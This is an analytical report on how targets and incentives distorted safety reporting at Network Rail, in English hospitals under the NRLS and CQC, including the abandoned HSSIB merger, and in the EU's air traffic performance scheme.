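Network Rail owns and runs the tracks, signals, bridges and tunnels of Britain's main railway. In 2010 it employed around 35,000 people, and about 65,500 more worked on its projects for contractors. It set yearly targets for injuries to both groups, and the number of reported injuries fell. A review published in January 2011 estimated that 500 to 600 injuries had gone unreported over five years, although the law required employers to report them.

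### The law and the targets

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 1995 (RIDDOR) require British employers to report certain workplace injuries to a public authority. Railway companies reported theirs to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR). ORR both regulated safety across the industry and set Network Rail's funding, according to its *Health and Safety Report 2012* (2012).

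Under RIDDOR, major injuries include amputations and broken legs. A lost-time injury is less serious, but leaves someone unable to do the full range of their normal work for more than three days in a row, even if they never miss a shift. For example, if a track worker hurts his back and spends the next fortnight answering telephones because he can't lift anything, his employer must report a lost-time injury.

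Network Rail calculated its accident frequency rate by adding up deaths, major injuries and lost-time injuries over 12 months and dividing the total by the hours worked, so ten sprained backs counted the same as ten deaths. In 2008 the company added a second measure that weighted injuries by severity, but it kept setting targets for both.

In 2009/10 Network Rail recorded 0.159 injuries per 100,000 hours, below its target of 0.196, and set the next year's target at 0.150. It later corrected its records and put the 2009/10 rate at about 0.18. Because the original figure had left out some injuries, managers who thought they needed a 6% improvement to meet the new target needed about 17% if they reported honestly.

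### A suspicious ratio

ORR noticed that lost-time injuries were falling much faster than major ones. It mentioned this in papers it sent to Network Rail about 2007/08 and 2008/09, but did not ask for an analysis until April 2010. Meanwhile the union Unite was attacking the company for paying directors millions of pounds in bonuses based partly on its safety record. SHP's *Network Rail’s accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010) describes how Unite showed the company's chairman data suggesting that contractors had failed to report around 700 incidents. He asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, to investigate.

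RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) starts from the idea that serious accidents are rarer than minor ones. In the 1930s H.W. Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Later studies found different numbers, but a workplace with as many major injuries as lesser ones still looks odd. The reviewers calculated how many lost-time injuries Network Rail had recorded for each major injury:

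| | 2005/06 | 2007/08 | 2009/10 | About 24 weeks from summer 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance (mostly Network Rail's staff) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Infrastructure projects (mostly contractors' workers) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The last column covers the period after Network Rail briefed staff and contractors again on what RIDDOR required. The ratio was about 3.4 in mining and utilities and about 2 in construction, and the reviewers judged 3 reasonable for railway work. They used it to estimate how many lost-time injuries there should have been for the known number of major ones, and compared this with the 854 recorded for maintenance and projects. By this estimate, about 590 were missing, some 480 of them in projects. A ratio of 2.7, the combined figure after the new briefing, put the number missing at about 500.

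The shortfall was 37% to 42% of all lost-time injuries in those two parts of the company, and 27% to 34% in the company as a whole. Network Rail said "around 34%" in its public response, carried in Global Railway Review's *Network Rail welcomes publication of independent safety report* (2011).

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of 3 as the ratio. Infrastructure projects, which resemble construction, had roughly 40 to 60 major injuries a year. With construction's ratio of 2, the number missing from projects would have fallen from about 480 to between 180 and 280. The reviewers had a reason not to use that ratio, since Britain's Health and Safety Executive believed that construction firms also under-reported lesser injuries. But this makes construction a poor guide to whether the estimate is too high or too low.

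Network Rail searched five years of its own files and added a net 76 lost-time injuries, roughly one in seven of those that RSSB thought were missing. The company explained that many records lacked the necessary detail and that it was too late to question the people involved. The search would also have missed any injury that nobody recorded.

The company's directors attributed the falling rate to safety improvements. They had introduced better gloves and banned the use of Stanley knives for stripping cables, which would prevent cuts but few major injuries such as broken legs. If these measures were the main cause, injuries too minor to report under RIDDOR should also have fallen steeply, but they rose from about 14 per major injury to about 18.

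The best evidence of under-reporting is the rise in injuries classed as lost-time after the new briefing. In about 24 weeks of 2009/10, Network Rail and its contractors recorded 835 minor injuries and classed 32 as lost-time. In the same weeks of 2010/11, they recorded 801 and classed 82 as lost-time. Gloves cannot explain that rise, and minor injuries are unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse. The rise shows that a large share of lost-time injuries had probably been missing from the earlier count, though it does not confirm the figure of 500 to 600.

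### Pressure on maintenance managers

From October 2007 Network Rail ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table. In 2008/09 a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury but could earn up to 80 for a good report and follow-up. A unit could lose more points through a separate scheme, which gave teams certificates for going 100, 200, 300 or 365 days without a reportable injury. Teams that reached 365 days also received fleeces and mugs. By 2009/10, an average-sized unit that lost its 365-day certificate because of one reported injury also lost about 4,300 points.

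This was less decisive than it sounds, since every unit finished that year with at least 28,400 points per 100 staff. When Network Rail recalculated the table without injuries and certificates, no unit moved more than nine places. But managers in the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance. After a reportable injury, the section manager also had to travel to London to see him. The reviewers thought these meetings were group discussions about safety, but managers expected a reprimand. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

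Some section managers passed the pressure on by denying overtime to people who reported accidents or giving them bad shifts. Workers also had reason to keep quiet because the company was cutting jobs and many of them believed that time off for an injury would count against them under its sickness policy. Frontline staff told the reviewers that the league table alone would not stop them reporting.

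RSSB found no direct formula linking injury rates to directors' bonuses, which Unite had focused on. The committee that set the 2009/10 bonuses noted a reported 30% fall in the accident rate, but three workers had died, and it cut the awards by a fifth, mainly because of safety. Correct accident figures would probably have made little difference to the awards. Below director level, injury rates or league table scores affected some managers' performance ratings, which could affect their bonuses. The reviewers did not think this link had been a significant cause of under-reporting.

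They also found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries. Many people they interviewed cared deeply about safety, and some units had used the league table to make real improvements, such as doing more work on track closed to trains. But the directors had failed to consider how people might respond to the targets, and had failed to set up an independent check on the reports.

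### Pressure on contractors

The league table applied almost entirely to maintenance, but about 80% of the estimated missing injuries were in infrastructure projects, where contractors did most of the work. Even if the estimate used the lower ratio from construction, most of the missing injuries would still be in projects. Commercial pressure therefore probably mattered more than the league table.

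Network Rail gave each large contractor an accident rate target and circulated the results. A firm might have only one or two reportable injuries a year, so one more could put it over the target. In 2006 Network Rail suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding for new work because of its safety performance. Other contractors believed a high accident rate was the reason, and some thought Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly.

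Four track renewal companies also competed for shares of a bonus pot worth up to £1 million a year. The accident rate made up only 6% of their score, but one injury could cost a company as much as £100,000 if it changed the companies' ranking. Losing future contracts would have been much worse. At a meeting of contractors in December 2010, one said that a Network Rail route director would phone a contractor's managing director on Monday mornings and yell at him about injuries over the weekend.

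The main contractors passed their targets on to subcontractors. Workers on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, did perhaps 80% of the contract labour. They feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an injury. Reporting an accident could also cost their workmates wages, because everyone nearby might have to take a drug and alcohol test and then wait up to ten days without pay for the results.

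Nobody at the top had to order anyone to conceal injuries. Network Rail wanted safer contractors, the contractor wanted its next contract, and the labourer wanted to work the following week. A government could create similar incentives at each level if it graded private AI regulators on incidents at the developers they oversee.

### Light duties

A manager could avoid recording a lost-time injury by bringing the worker back quickly to an easier job. RIDDOR still required a report if the worker could not do his normal work for more than three days. But Network Rail's accident form had a space only for days lost, and its database flagged an injury as reportable only if that number was more than three. A track worker moved to answering telephones would have had zero days lost, so the database would not have flagged his injury.

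A manager could therefore break the law by filling in the form correctly. During these years, Network Rail also encouraged injured staff to return to work on light duties, which the government recommended and which can help them. This could have reduced recorded injuries without anyone intending to hide them.

RSSB nevertheless concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. It heard of companies with unwritten policies against reporting, of managers who avoided checking on injured workers, and of payments to staff for returning on light duties so that their injuries would not count. Some contractors also moved working hours from one project to another to make an accident rate look lower.

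This evidence came from 81 interviews and a confidential reporting line, which the reviewers acknowledged were not a representative sample. Of the 36 people who gave information through the line, 31 believed there was a problem, but people who thought reporting was fine had little reason to call. The sample may also have missed people under pressure, because some managers withheld the notice about the line from their staff. The interviews show that some people hid injuries, but not whether most of the missing reports came from fear or from misunderstanding. The quick improvement after the briefing fits either explanation, because the briefing clarified the rules just as managers learned that the regulator was watching.

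### A legal duty was not enough

Although these reports were mandatory, a large share of them never reached ORR. RIDDOR required the employer to report injuries, but the employer often relied on injured workers to come forward, and reporting an injury could harm both. ORR could not tell which injuries had gone unreported.

The duty to report did help ORR notice the problem. RIDDOR gave every industry the same definition of a lost-time injury, so ORR had a ratio it could compare across industries. Near misses have no such benchmark, because estimates of how many occur for each accident vary too widely.

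Near misses are easier to hide than injuries because they usually leave no evidence other than the report. When a worker injures his back, his workmates see him limping, and a hospital or payroll clerk may have a record. Penalties for near misses would therefore probably suppress more reports than the penalties for lost-time injuries did.

How easily an injury could be hidden only partly explains whether people reported it. Injuries that caused no lost time were easy to conceal, yet people kept reporting them. These injuries did not count towards the accident frequency rate, and maintenance units earned five league-table points for each one they reported. Units also earned five points for most near-miss reports and 100 for reporting a near miss with a train. The incentives affected which events people were willing to record, as well as how many.

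Rewards had their own problems. Units earned a point for every hazard they removed, and one unit counted every needle in a pile of hypodermic needles as a separate hazard. Points also did nothing to reduce the trouble a report could cause the person who made it. A contractor told the reviewers about the driver of a track maintenance machine who came across a gang of workers he had not been told about. They were all standing in a safe place, but he reported it because he thought it held a small lesson. Network Rail classed it as a near miss and opened a full investigation, and he had to take time off and travel to give evidence. He later said he would not have reported it if he had known this would happen.

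### Did reporting recover?

Network Rail removed injuries and injury-free certificates from its 2010/11 league table. It changed its accident form to record whether an injured worker could do their normal job. It also agreed to monitor the ratio of injuries at its 15 largest contractors and share the results with ORR. RSSB recommended that Network Rail keep measuring injury rates but stop using them as targets and remove them from bonuses and personal objectives.

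ORR and Network Rail jointly appointed the engineering firm Arup to check the company's data. Arup's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (2012) confirms that Network Rail had abolished the links to bonuses and had dropped injury targets except at the top level, where the government required one. In maintenance, the ratio of lost-time to major injuries rose from 0.95 in 2009/10 to 4.5 in roughly the first seven months of 2011/12. These figures exaggerate the rise, because 0.95 is lower than the corrected 1.5 in RSSB's review, but 4.5 is still well above the 3 that the reviewers had assumed.

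The recovery was weaker in projects, where the ratio rose from 0.45 to 1.6. This was below both the 2 that Arup expected from construction and the 2.5 in the weeks after the briefing. Either some contractors had gone back to hiding injuries, or a ratio of 3 had always been too high for this kind of work. The contractors' workers had also gained less from the reforms, because Network Rail could abolish its own bonus links more easily than it could remove a labourer's fear of not being hired again.

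A year later, Arup's *AO/038* (2013) compared six contractors' injury records with ORR's. Four contractors' records matched, and the other two had reported more injuries than ORR had on file. This is reassuring about the contractors' paperwork, but the check could not reveal injuries that workers never mentioned to their employers.

By then the maintenance league table no longer existed. The ratio had become an indicator for managers to monitor, and RSSB had warned against using it as a rigid measure of performance. A company under pressure to show a healthy ratio could improve it by recording fewer major injuries.

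Network Rail received only about 1,200 near-miss reports in 2011, according to RailStaff (2012). Gareth Llewellyn, who was responsible for safety at the company, compared this with about 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell and took the low number as a sign of a poor safety culture. The comparison is crude because the two companies do very different work, but 1,200 is few for a railway with some 100,000 people working on it. By 2013 Network Rail had set up a telephone number for reporting near misses and was training managers to encourage its use. It told Arup that reports were increasing.

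## Incident reporting in English hospitals

The regulator of English hospitals has treated frequent reporting as a good sign, whereas Network Rail's targets rewarded companies for reporting fewer injuries. The regulator's reasoning is that staff who trust their employer should report more of what goes wrong. This approach gives hospitals less reason to hide near misses. But a high reporting rate can also mean that a lot is going wrong, and a study of nearly six million reports found no reliable way to distinguish between the two explanations.

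### From the ward to a national database

The National Health Service (NHS) launched the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) in 2003. *Organisational reporting and learning systems* recounts that the launch followed an influential official report, *An Organisation with a Memory*, which called for the NHS to replace its culture of blame with an open, fair and just one.

If a nurse draws up ten times the prescribed dose of insulin but notices before injecting it, she reports this to her hospital on a form. The form has fields for the patient's age, the place, the date and the degree of harm, and space to describe what happened, why, and how the hospital could have prevented it. According to *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, the hospital then analyses the report, anonymises it and sends it to the NRLS in a batch. Staff could also report to the NRLS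 directly.

The NRLS defined a patient safety incident as anything unintended or unexpected that harmed a patient or could have done so. The nurse's near miss therefore qualifies, but the database had no separate category for near misses. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* explains that the database grouped them under "no harm" with errors that reached a patient but did no damage. According to the same article, a new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, replaced the NRLS in 2023.

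Anonymising the report protected the nurse but not her hospital, because almost every report in the database carried a code for the organisation. The NHS could therefore calculate a reporting rate for each of its trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and it published these rates. NASA, by contrast, agreed to keep the names of individual airlines out of its database.

The number of reports grew quickly. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million a year by 2013. By then the NRLS held over nine million reports from all kinds of NHS organisation, whereas NASA's system took fifty years to receive 2.3 million.

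*A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* accepts that the NRLS could be considered highly successful at gathering reports, but cites long-term studies that found little evidence of care becoming safer. The reports may still have been useful, since care might have become worse without them, but these findings make the number of reports a poor measure of learning.

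### How the regulator used the rates

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals and other health services in England and can prosecute those that fail to provide safe care. According to Howell and colleagues, by 2015 it was assessing individual hospitals' incident reporting rates. A major inquiry into failings at one hospital had expressed some disbelief that this was not already routine.

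According to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*, one of the CQC's key safety indicators was how readily an organisation reported incidents and learned from them. Organisations had to report severe harm, and the CQC advised them to report everything else too, including near misses. Under this approach, an organisation that reports very little gives the regulator cause for concern.

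When organisations file very few reports, it is sensible to infer that they are under-reporting. Family doctors' practices filed only 8,383 reports between October 2016 and September 2017, or about one per practice. It is hard to believe that a practice has only one incident a year that could have harmed a patient. Primary care staff in London told interviewers that they had too little time for reporting, and that dealing with safety concerns brought disincentives and few benefits.

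The difference between two hospitals that both report a lot is much harder to interpret. In 2011 the median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions, and the middle half of trusts fell within a range of about two reports per 100. A trust at the top of that range might have more candid staff than one at the bottom, or more errors, or both.

### Comparing the rates with other measures

If a hospital's reporting rate indicated either good or poor safety, it should be consistent with other evidence about the hospital. Hutchinson and colleagues tested this in a 2009 study of the reporting system's early years. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, trusts with higher reporting rates had a better safety culture, as measured by the NHS Staff Survey, but high rates were not associated with poor patient outcomes. Hutchinson and colleagues thought low reporting almost certainly explained why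 they found no link with outcomes.

By 2015 there were far more reports, so Howell's team could test that explanation. They studied acute trusts, 148 of which had reported over the decade, and left out specialist hospitals to make the comparison fairer. For 2011, they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with its staffing, its size, its patients' ratings of their care, and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. They also used the staff survey, which a median of 399 people per trust had answered. They hypothesized that better hospitals would report more.

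The table gives some of the correlations they found with the overall reporting rate. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link.

| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
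| Risk-adjusted death rate | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' overall rating of care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Number of beds | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff get feedback on changes made after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

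Reporting was not significantly linked to death rates or patients' ratings. Its correlation with death rates was −0.01, which, with this many trusts, rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. Hutchinson's team had thought low reporting might be hiding a link, but none appeared with the extra reports.

Reporting rates were not significantly higher at trusts where more staff said in the staff survey that they had seen an incident. They were higher at trusts that encouraged reporting and lower at trusts that staff regarded as punitive. This suggests that the rate depends at least partly on people's willingness to report, which offers some support for the CQC's approach.

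This support is limited, however, because even the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a hospital that receives many reports has more to give its staff feedback about. Six of the nine survey questions had p-values below 0.05, more than chance would usually produce, but the answers are probably related, since someone who likes their employer may answer all the questions favourably.

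The measures of outcome are not very good either. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak association between a hospital's adjusted death rate and its proportion of avoidable deaths, and patients may not notice unsafe care. A reporting rate could therefore contain some information about safety that neither measure picks up. Two real effects could also cancel out if safer hospitals report a larger share of their incidents but have fewer to report. In either case, a regulator cannot recover the information from the rate alone. Howell and colleagues concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess hospital safety.

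### Candour or danger?

The same ambiguity arises when comparing locations within a hospital. The odds that a report described an incident that did no harm were about three times as high in pharmacies as in the comparison location. If 70% of the comparison reports described no harm, about 88% of the pharmacy reports would. Howell and colleagues suggest that this may reflect excellent reporting, because pharmacists systematically check patients' medicines and so find errors before they cause harm. They concede that pharmacies may simply have more near misses.

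Trusts with more doctors per bed had a lower rate of reported harm, though their overall reporting rate was not significantly different. More doctors may make care safer, but doctors file fewer reports than other staff, so hospitals with more of them might just record less of the harm that occurs. This is hard to settle from the database because only 16% of reports included the type of staff member who filed them.

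In 2007, Sari and colleagues compared incident reports at an NHS hospital with patients' case notes to see how many incidents had gone unreported. According to Howell and colleagues, Sari's team found that the reporting system had identified only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. Staff may not record every error in case notes either, so the true share could be even lower.

The 5% figure comes from one hospital in the system's early years, and reporting grew a great deal afterwards. In the United States, the health department's inspector general found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of harm to Medicare patients, and in 2025 that they captured about half. Differences in method and in the definition of harm may explain some of the gap.

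Counts of incident reports are especially unstable when staff report only a small share of incidents. If staff report 5% of incidents and a publicity campaign persuades them to report another 5%, the number of reports doubles. In a hospital that already reports 80%, the same five-point rise would increase the number by only about 6%. Rates based on a small share can therefore change sharply from year to year even if patient safety has not changed.

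### What happens when more reports earn a better score

A regulator that wants candour might go further than the CQC's indicator and give hospitals a better grade for every additional report. The nurse's manager would then have a reason to welcome the report about the insulin, which is an improvement on Network Rail's targets. But he would have the same reason to welcome reports of a late lunch or a missing pillow, provided that someone could argue that each might have led to harm. The NRLS's broad definition makes that easy to argue, and its "no harm" category would have grouped such reports with the one about the insulin.

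Trivial reports take time to write and read, and they leave the staff who sort them less time for serious ones. Network Rail had this problem on a small scale when one unit earned points for reporting every needle in a pile. It is hard to tell from studies like Howell's how far English hospitals have padded their figures, because these studies used the coded fields on each form and not the descriptions of what happened.

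A grade based on the number of reports also penalises some improvements. For example, a hospital's pharmacists might catch and report 300 prescriptions for tenfold overdoses a year until the hospital buys software that blocks them. Patients would be safer, but the hospital would file 300 fewer reports a year and fall in the ranking. A rival that kept its paper charts and went on reporting 300 near misses would keep its grade.

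Grading hospitals on the proportion of their reported incidents that did no harm would avoid some of these problems. About 70% of the reports in Howell's decade of data were of this kind, and a high proportion could mean that staff notice problems early. But the person who reports an incident also records its level of harm. Staff under pressure could record a patient's bruised hip as "no harm" and raise the hospital's score without omitting a report, much as managers at Dallas-Fort Worth moved controllers' errors into other categories.

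Howell and colleagues recommend two changes instead. The first is to define a few specific incidents precisely and focus national reporting on them, as Hong Kong has done with a mandatory list. This would make counts more comparable, though a hospital could still fail to report an event on the list. The second is to analyse the written descriptions for the reasons incidents happen, since they suspect the real value of the reports lies there. For example, a good account of how a nurse misread a confusing insulin syringe can be useful even if nobody knows how many others have made the same mistake.

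### A safe space for investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates NHS incidents in depth and keeps what staff say confidential. In 2023 it replaced a body that the government had created in 2017 and modelled on the accident investigation bodies of other industries. HSSIB can enter premises and demand documents, but its purpose is to find the causes of harm and recommend changes without blaming anyone.

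The law forbids the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) to disclose protected material from its investigations unless a statutory exception applies. This protection is known as the safe space. If a surgeon tells an investigator that his team skipped the final swab count because the operating list was running late, HSSIB can use that to explain why counts get skipped. It cannot ordinarily give his account to his employer or to the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The safe space does not cover the routine reports that staff send to the national database.

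Confidentiality can also work against patients. Ministers planned to apply a similar ban on disclosure to NHS trusts' own investigations, but abandoned the plan in 2018. AvMA, a charity for harmed patients, objected in *Victory for common sense, patient safety and openness* that trusts would have been unable to share the information even with the patients and families concerned. It argued that this conflicted with the duty of candour, which requires health services to be open with patients they have harmed. A parliamentary committee called the proposal "wholly misconceived".

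Maternity care shows why investigators consider the boundary of the safe space important. Dash's review of patient safety claimed that HSSIB could not take on an existing programme of maternity investigations because the law did not provide for it. An MP disputed this in a Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*. He said the programme had stayed outside HSSIB because its investigations had begun without safe-space protection, so their evidence could be used in legal proceedings.

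### The proposal to move HSSIB into the CQC

Penny Dash carried out that review, which the health secretary commissioned in 2024. She had already reviewed the CQC and found serious problems there. In UK Parliament's *Report on patient safety across the Health and Care landscape in England* (2025), the health secretary told MPs that Dash's earlier review showed the regulator "had been letting people down", but that it was recovering under new management. Her second review, published in July 2025, recommended transferring HSSIB's investigations to the CQC. The government accepted this and put the transfer in its Health Bill.

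The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (May 2026) sets out the case for the merger. Dash had found considerable duplication among safety bodies, as well as investigations that produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. The department expected hospitals to pay more attention to recommendations from their own regulator, and thought the CQC's inspectors and HSSIB's investigators could learn from each other. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, welcomed Dash's recognition that safety oversight had become more complex.

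The safe space would have continued after HSSIB moved into the CQC. HSSIB's staff were to become a separate unit, which would still have been unable to share protected material with the rest of the CQC unless an exception applied. The government also promised to delay the transfer until it was satisfied that the CQC had improved.

Unused recommendations are a real problem, as the controllers at Reagan National found. But merging the CQC and HSSIB would have dealt with this only indirectly. The CQC can already ask hospitals what they have done about HSSIB's published recommendations, and after the merger its inspectors would still have had no access to the confidential evidence behind them.

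Opponents worried mainly that staff would become less willing to share information. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes a discussion among NHS patient safety managers, who feared that combining investigation with regulation would have this effect and create conflicts of interest. They also doubted that the legal protections would last, or that staff would continue to trust them. The same bill would have extended the time limit for CQC prosecutions from three years after an offence to five, giving staff further reason to see the CQC as an enforcer.

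When the government announced the legislation in May, HSSIB (2026) stressed that keeping investigation separate from regulation inside the CQC was central to preserving the trust of patients, families and staff. It did not publicly reject its merger with the CQC. In a committee debate in July (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026), the health minister Karin Smyth accepted that staff were afraid to speak up. She wanted the NHS to end that culture and keep what HSSIB had learned about providing a safe space.

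The CQC also objected, even though it stood to gain the new powers. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* quotes its written evidence to a parliamentary committee. The CQC said it had yet to determine whether any practical arrangement could "completely resolve this conflict", and warned of "a potential risk to patient safety on which we cannot take action".

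Suppose the surgeon makes his admission about the swabs to a CQC investigator. The CQC now holds evidence of a continuing danger, but its inspectors may be unable to see it. If the investigator keeps the evidence confidential and a patient is later harmed, the public will ask why the CQC did nothing. If the investigator passes it on, other surgeons may stop talking. A separate HSSIB faces the same choice between confidentiality and action, but the CQC does not have to answer for information it never received.

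Pulse Today reported that the CQC also told the committee the transfer could make its existing work harder, and asked for legal certainty in the bill. According to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*, the CQC feared having to argue against itself in the High Court. That could presumably happen if its enforcement staff sought protected material that its investigators wanted to withhold.

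The merger never took place, so how much it would have reduced candour is unknown. The best comparison is the FAA's 1975 reporting programme, which offered generous immunity but drew few reports until NASA took over as custodian. The comparison is imperfect because pilots had particular reasons to distrust the FAA, and HSSIB's investigators can seek people out instead of waiting for reports. Still, it is risky to assume that people would trust a legal barrier inside an enforcer as much as a separate organisation.

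The government dropped the plan in October 2026, while the bill was before the House of Lords. On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care revised its fact sheet to say that the proposals now preserved HSSIB's current status in legislation. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) lists amendments for the Lords committee dated as late as 24 November, so the bill had not become law by then. HSSIB remained a separate public body, though the department still sponsors it.

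## Safety targets for air traffic services in Europe

The European Union has graded its air traffic control organisations mainly on how well they manage safety. Since 2012 they have answered a questionnaire about how they find and control risks, and national regulators check the answers. The EU also monitors how often aircraft come too close together, but sets no target for this. In contrast, Network Rail, whose targets rewarded low counts, and the Care Quality Commission, which preferred high ones, both relied on counts that people could change by reporting more or less.

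### The performance scheme

The Single European Sky is an EU programme to make air traffic management more efficient across national borders. Its performance scheme covers air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control, such as Naviair in Denmark and LVNL in the Netherlands. The scheme has targets in four areas: safety, environment, capacity (mostly delays) and cost-efficiency. It runs in reference periods, so far 2012–2014, 2015–2019, 2020–2024 and 2025–2029.

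The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* (2019) sets out the current rules. Before each period, the Commission sets targets for the whole EU, with advice from a Performance Review Body and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. Each national supervisory authority, which regulates its country's provider, then draws up a plan with local targets, and the Commission checks that these are consistent with its own. If a provider misses a target, the country must take corrective measures and report them to the Commission.

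Providers can gain or lose money over their performance on delays, but not on safety, which the European Commission exempted from financial incentives "due to its overriding nature". Safety targets still affect charging in one small way, because a country may use a simpler system of charges only if it has met its safety, environment and capacity targets for three years.

### The indicators

EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision No 2011/017/R* (2011) describes the three safety indicators for the first period:

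- **Effectiveness of safety management.** Providers and states each answered a questionnaire about their own safety management.
- **Severity classification.** Providers and states reported whether they had used a common method to judge how serious each incident was.
- **Just culture.** Providers and states answered yes-or-no questions about their policies, their national law and how they handled reports.

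The first period had no EU-wide safety targets because the Commission wanted to test the indicators before setting any. Binding targets began in the second period.

| Period | EU-wide safety targets for providers |
|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | None |
| 2015–2019 | Level D in safety management, but level C for safety culture; use of the common severity method |
| 2020–2024 | Level D for safety risk management, level C for the other four objectives |
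| 2025–2029 | The same levels, on a harder questionnaire |

Since 2020 the questionnaire has been the only safety indicator with a target. Just culture survives as a topic within it, under safety culture.

In the early years the scheme measured regulators as well as the organisations they regulated. The states' questionnaire included safety law, enforcement policy, accident investigation and oversight of providers. EASA checked the answers against its own inspections and other information it had about the country. The targeted indicator now covers only providers.

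### How a provider gets its score

The questionnaire developed from a voluntary survey by Eurocontrol. Providers and regulators rated themselves, Eurocontrol interviewed them by telephone, and nobody published the results. EASA acknowledges in its note that the survey showed how well providers and regulators "thought" they were doing.

That was good enough for learning, but the EU was starting to use the survey to judge providers' performance. It was also introducing demanding targets for delays and costs, and wanted to use the safety indicator to make sure that providers did not meet them at the expense of safety. A task force from the Commission, EASA and Eurocontrol concluded that self-assessment was no longer enough and proposed a stricter check.

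Suppose one question asks how a provider learns from incidents. In the first period, the provider chose one of five levels:

- A: initiating
- B: planning and initial implementation
- C: implementing
- D: managing and measuring
- E: continuous improvement

If it chose D, it had to supply evidence, which might be records of the changes it had made after incidents and of whether they had worked. The national supervisory authority checked the answer, or appointed a qualified organisation to do so under the authority's supervision. The authority then sent the verified results to EASA and the Performance Review Body.

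At first, a formula weighted the answers to give an overall score and a score for each of five objectives: safety culture, policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The later targets depend on a provider's weakest answer instead, so good answers can't make up for a bad one. In the third period, for example, a provider that reached level D on two of the three risk management questions and level C on the other was at level C for that objective and missed the target.

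### Scoring one incident

The common severity method, the Risk Analysis Tool, gives points for how close an incident came to a collision and how well people controlled it. In an example from EASA's note, two aircraft come within 60% of the required horizontal distance and 30% of the vertical distance. The score is based on the larger percentage, which gives 3 points, and the speed at which the aircraft are approaching each other adds another 4.

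The controller noticed the conflict in time, but made an inadequate plan and carried it out inadequately. Each of these two failings adds 3 points, bringing air traffic control's part to 13, which the method classes as a significant incident. The aircraft's collision warning system should have issued a command but did not, which adds 10 points. The total of 23 makes the event as a whole a major incident.

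The EU never set a target for these scores. In the second period, *Union-wide performance targets for the key performance area of safety* required providers to use the method by 2017 for at least 80% of the reported occurrences that had affected their ability to provide a safe service, and by 2019 for all of them. A provider that classified its reports could meet the target regardless of how many it had or how serious they were. Hiding an incident would not have helped, since the percentage covered only reported incidents.

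### What the EU counts without a target

The European Commission also monitors two kinds of near miss under the current rules, losses of separation (which the EU calls separation infringements) and runway incursions. It divides the number of separation infringements by hours of controlled flight and the number of runway incursions by aircraft movements, which is fairer to busy providers than using raw totals. It also calculates separate rates for the events to which air traffic services contributed, so that a pilot's mistake does not count against the controllers.

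Neither adjustment accounts for differences in detection. Some providers find infringements automatically, but the definitions of the two rates do not require this or correct for it. If a provider installed software that searched radar tracks for infringements, a rise in its rate would be as hard to interpret as the rise in the FAA's error count.

The rates also cover only events with "a safety impact", so somebody has to judge whether each event had one. Under the severity method, an incident with 9 points has no safety effect and one with 10 is significant. A provider worried about its rate could look for a reason to take a point off a 10-point incident.

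The EU does set a target for its environmental indicator, which uses surveillance data to compare the routes aircraft flew with the shortest possible ones. Controllers can't improve the result by not reporting incidents. To count infringements from the same kind of data, the EU would need every provider to use comparable software and would have to replace the judgement about safety impact with a fixed rule.

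### Was the EU afraid of losing reports?

Some evidence suggests that the EU avoided targets for near misses in order to protect reporting, but that evidence is limited.

While designing the just culture indicator, the task force considered several measures based on reports. According to an annex to EASA's note, its members agreed that safety reporting "is not to be used as a performance indicator", because its purpose is to improve safety. They rejected the ratio of voluntary to mandatory reports because organisations could easily manipulate it. They also decided against counting suspended licences and dismissals, partly because people might falsify the records.

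These objections are close to those that Campbell's law would suggest, but the task force did not say that scoring would make people stop reporting. It was also discussing just culture, not targets for infringements. The EU chose the three indicators in a 2010 regulation, before the task force worked out how to measure them, so the task force's reasoning cannot explain that choice.

The Commission's own explanations are less helpful. The recitals on targets and incentives in the 2019 regulation stress that safety comes first but do not mention reporting. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3128* (2024), which revised the indicators for 2025, explains the new ones for environment and capacity but not the Commission's choices on safety.

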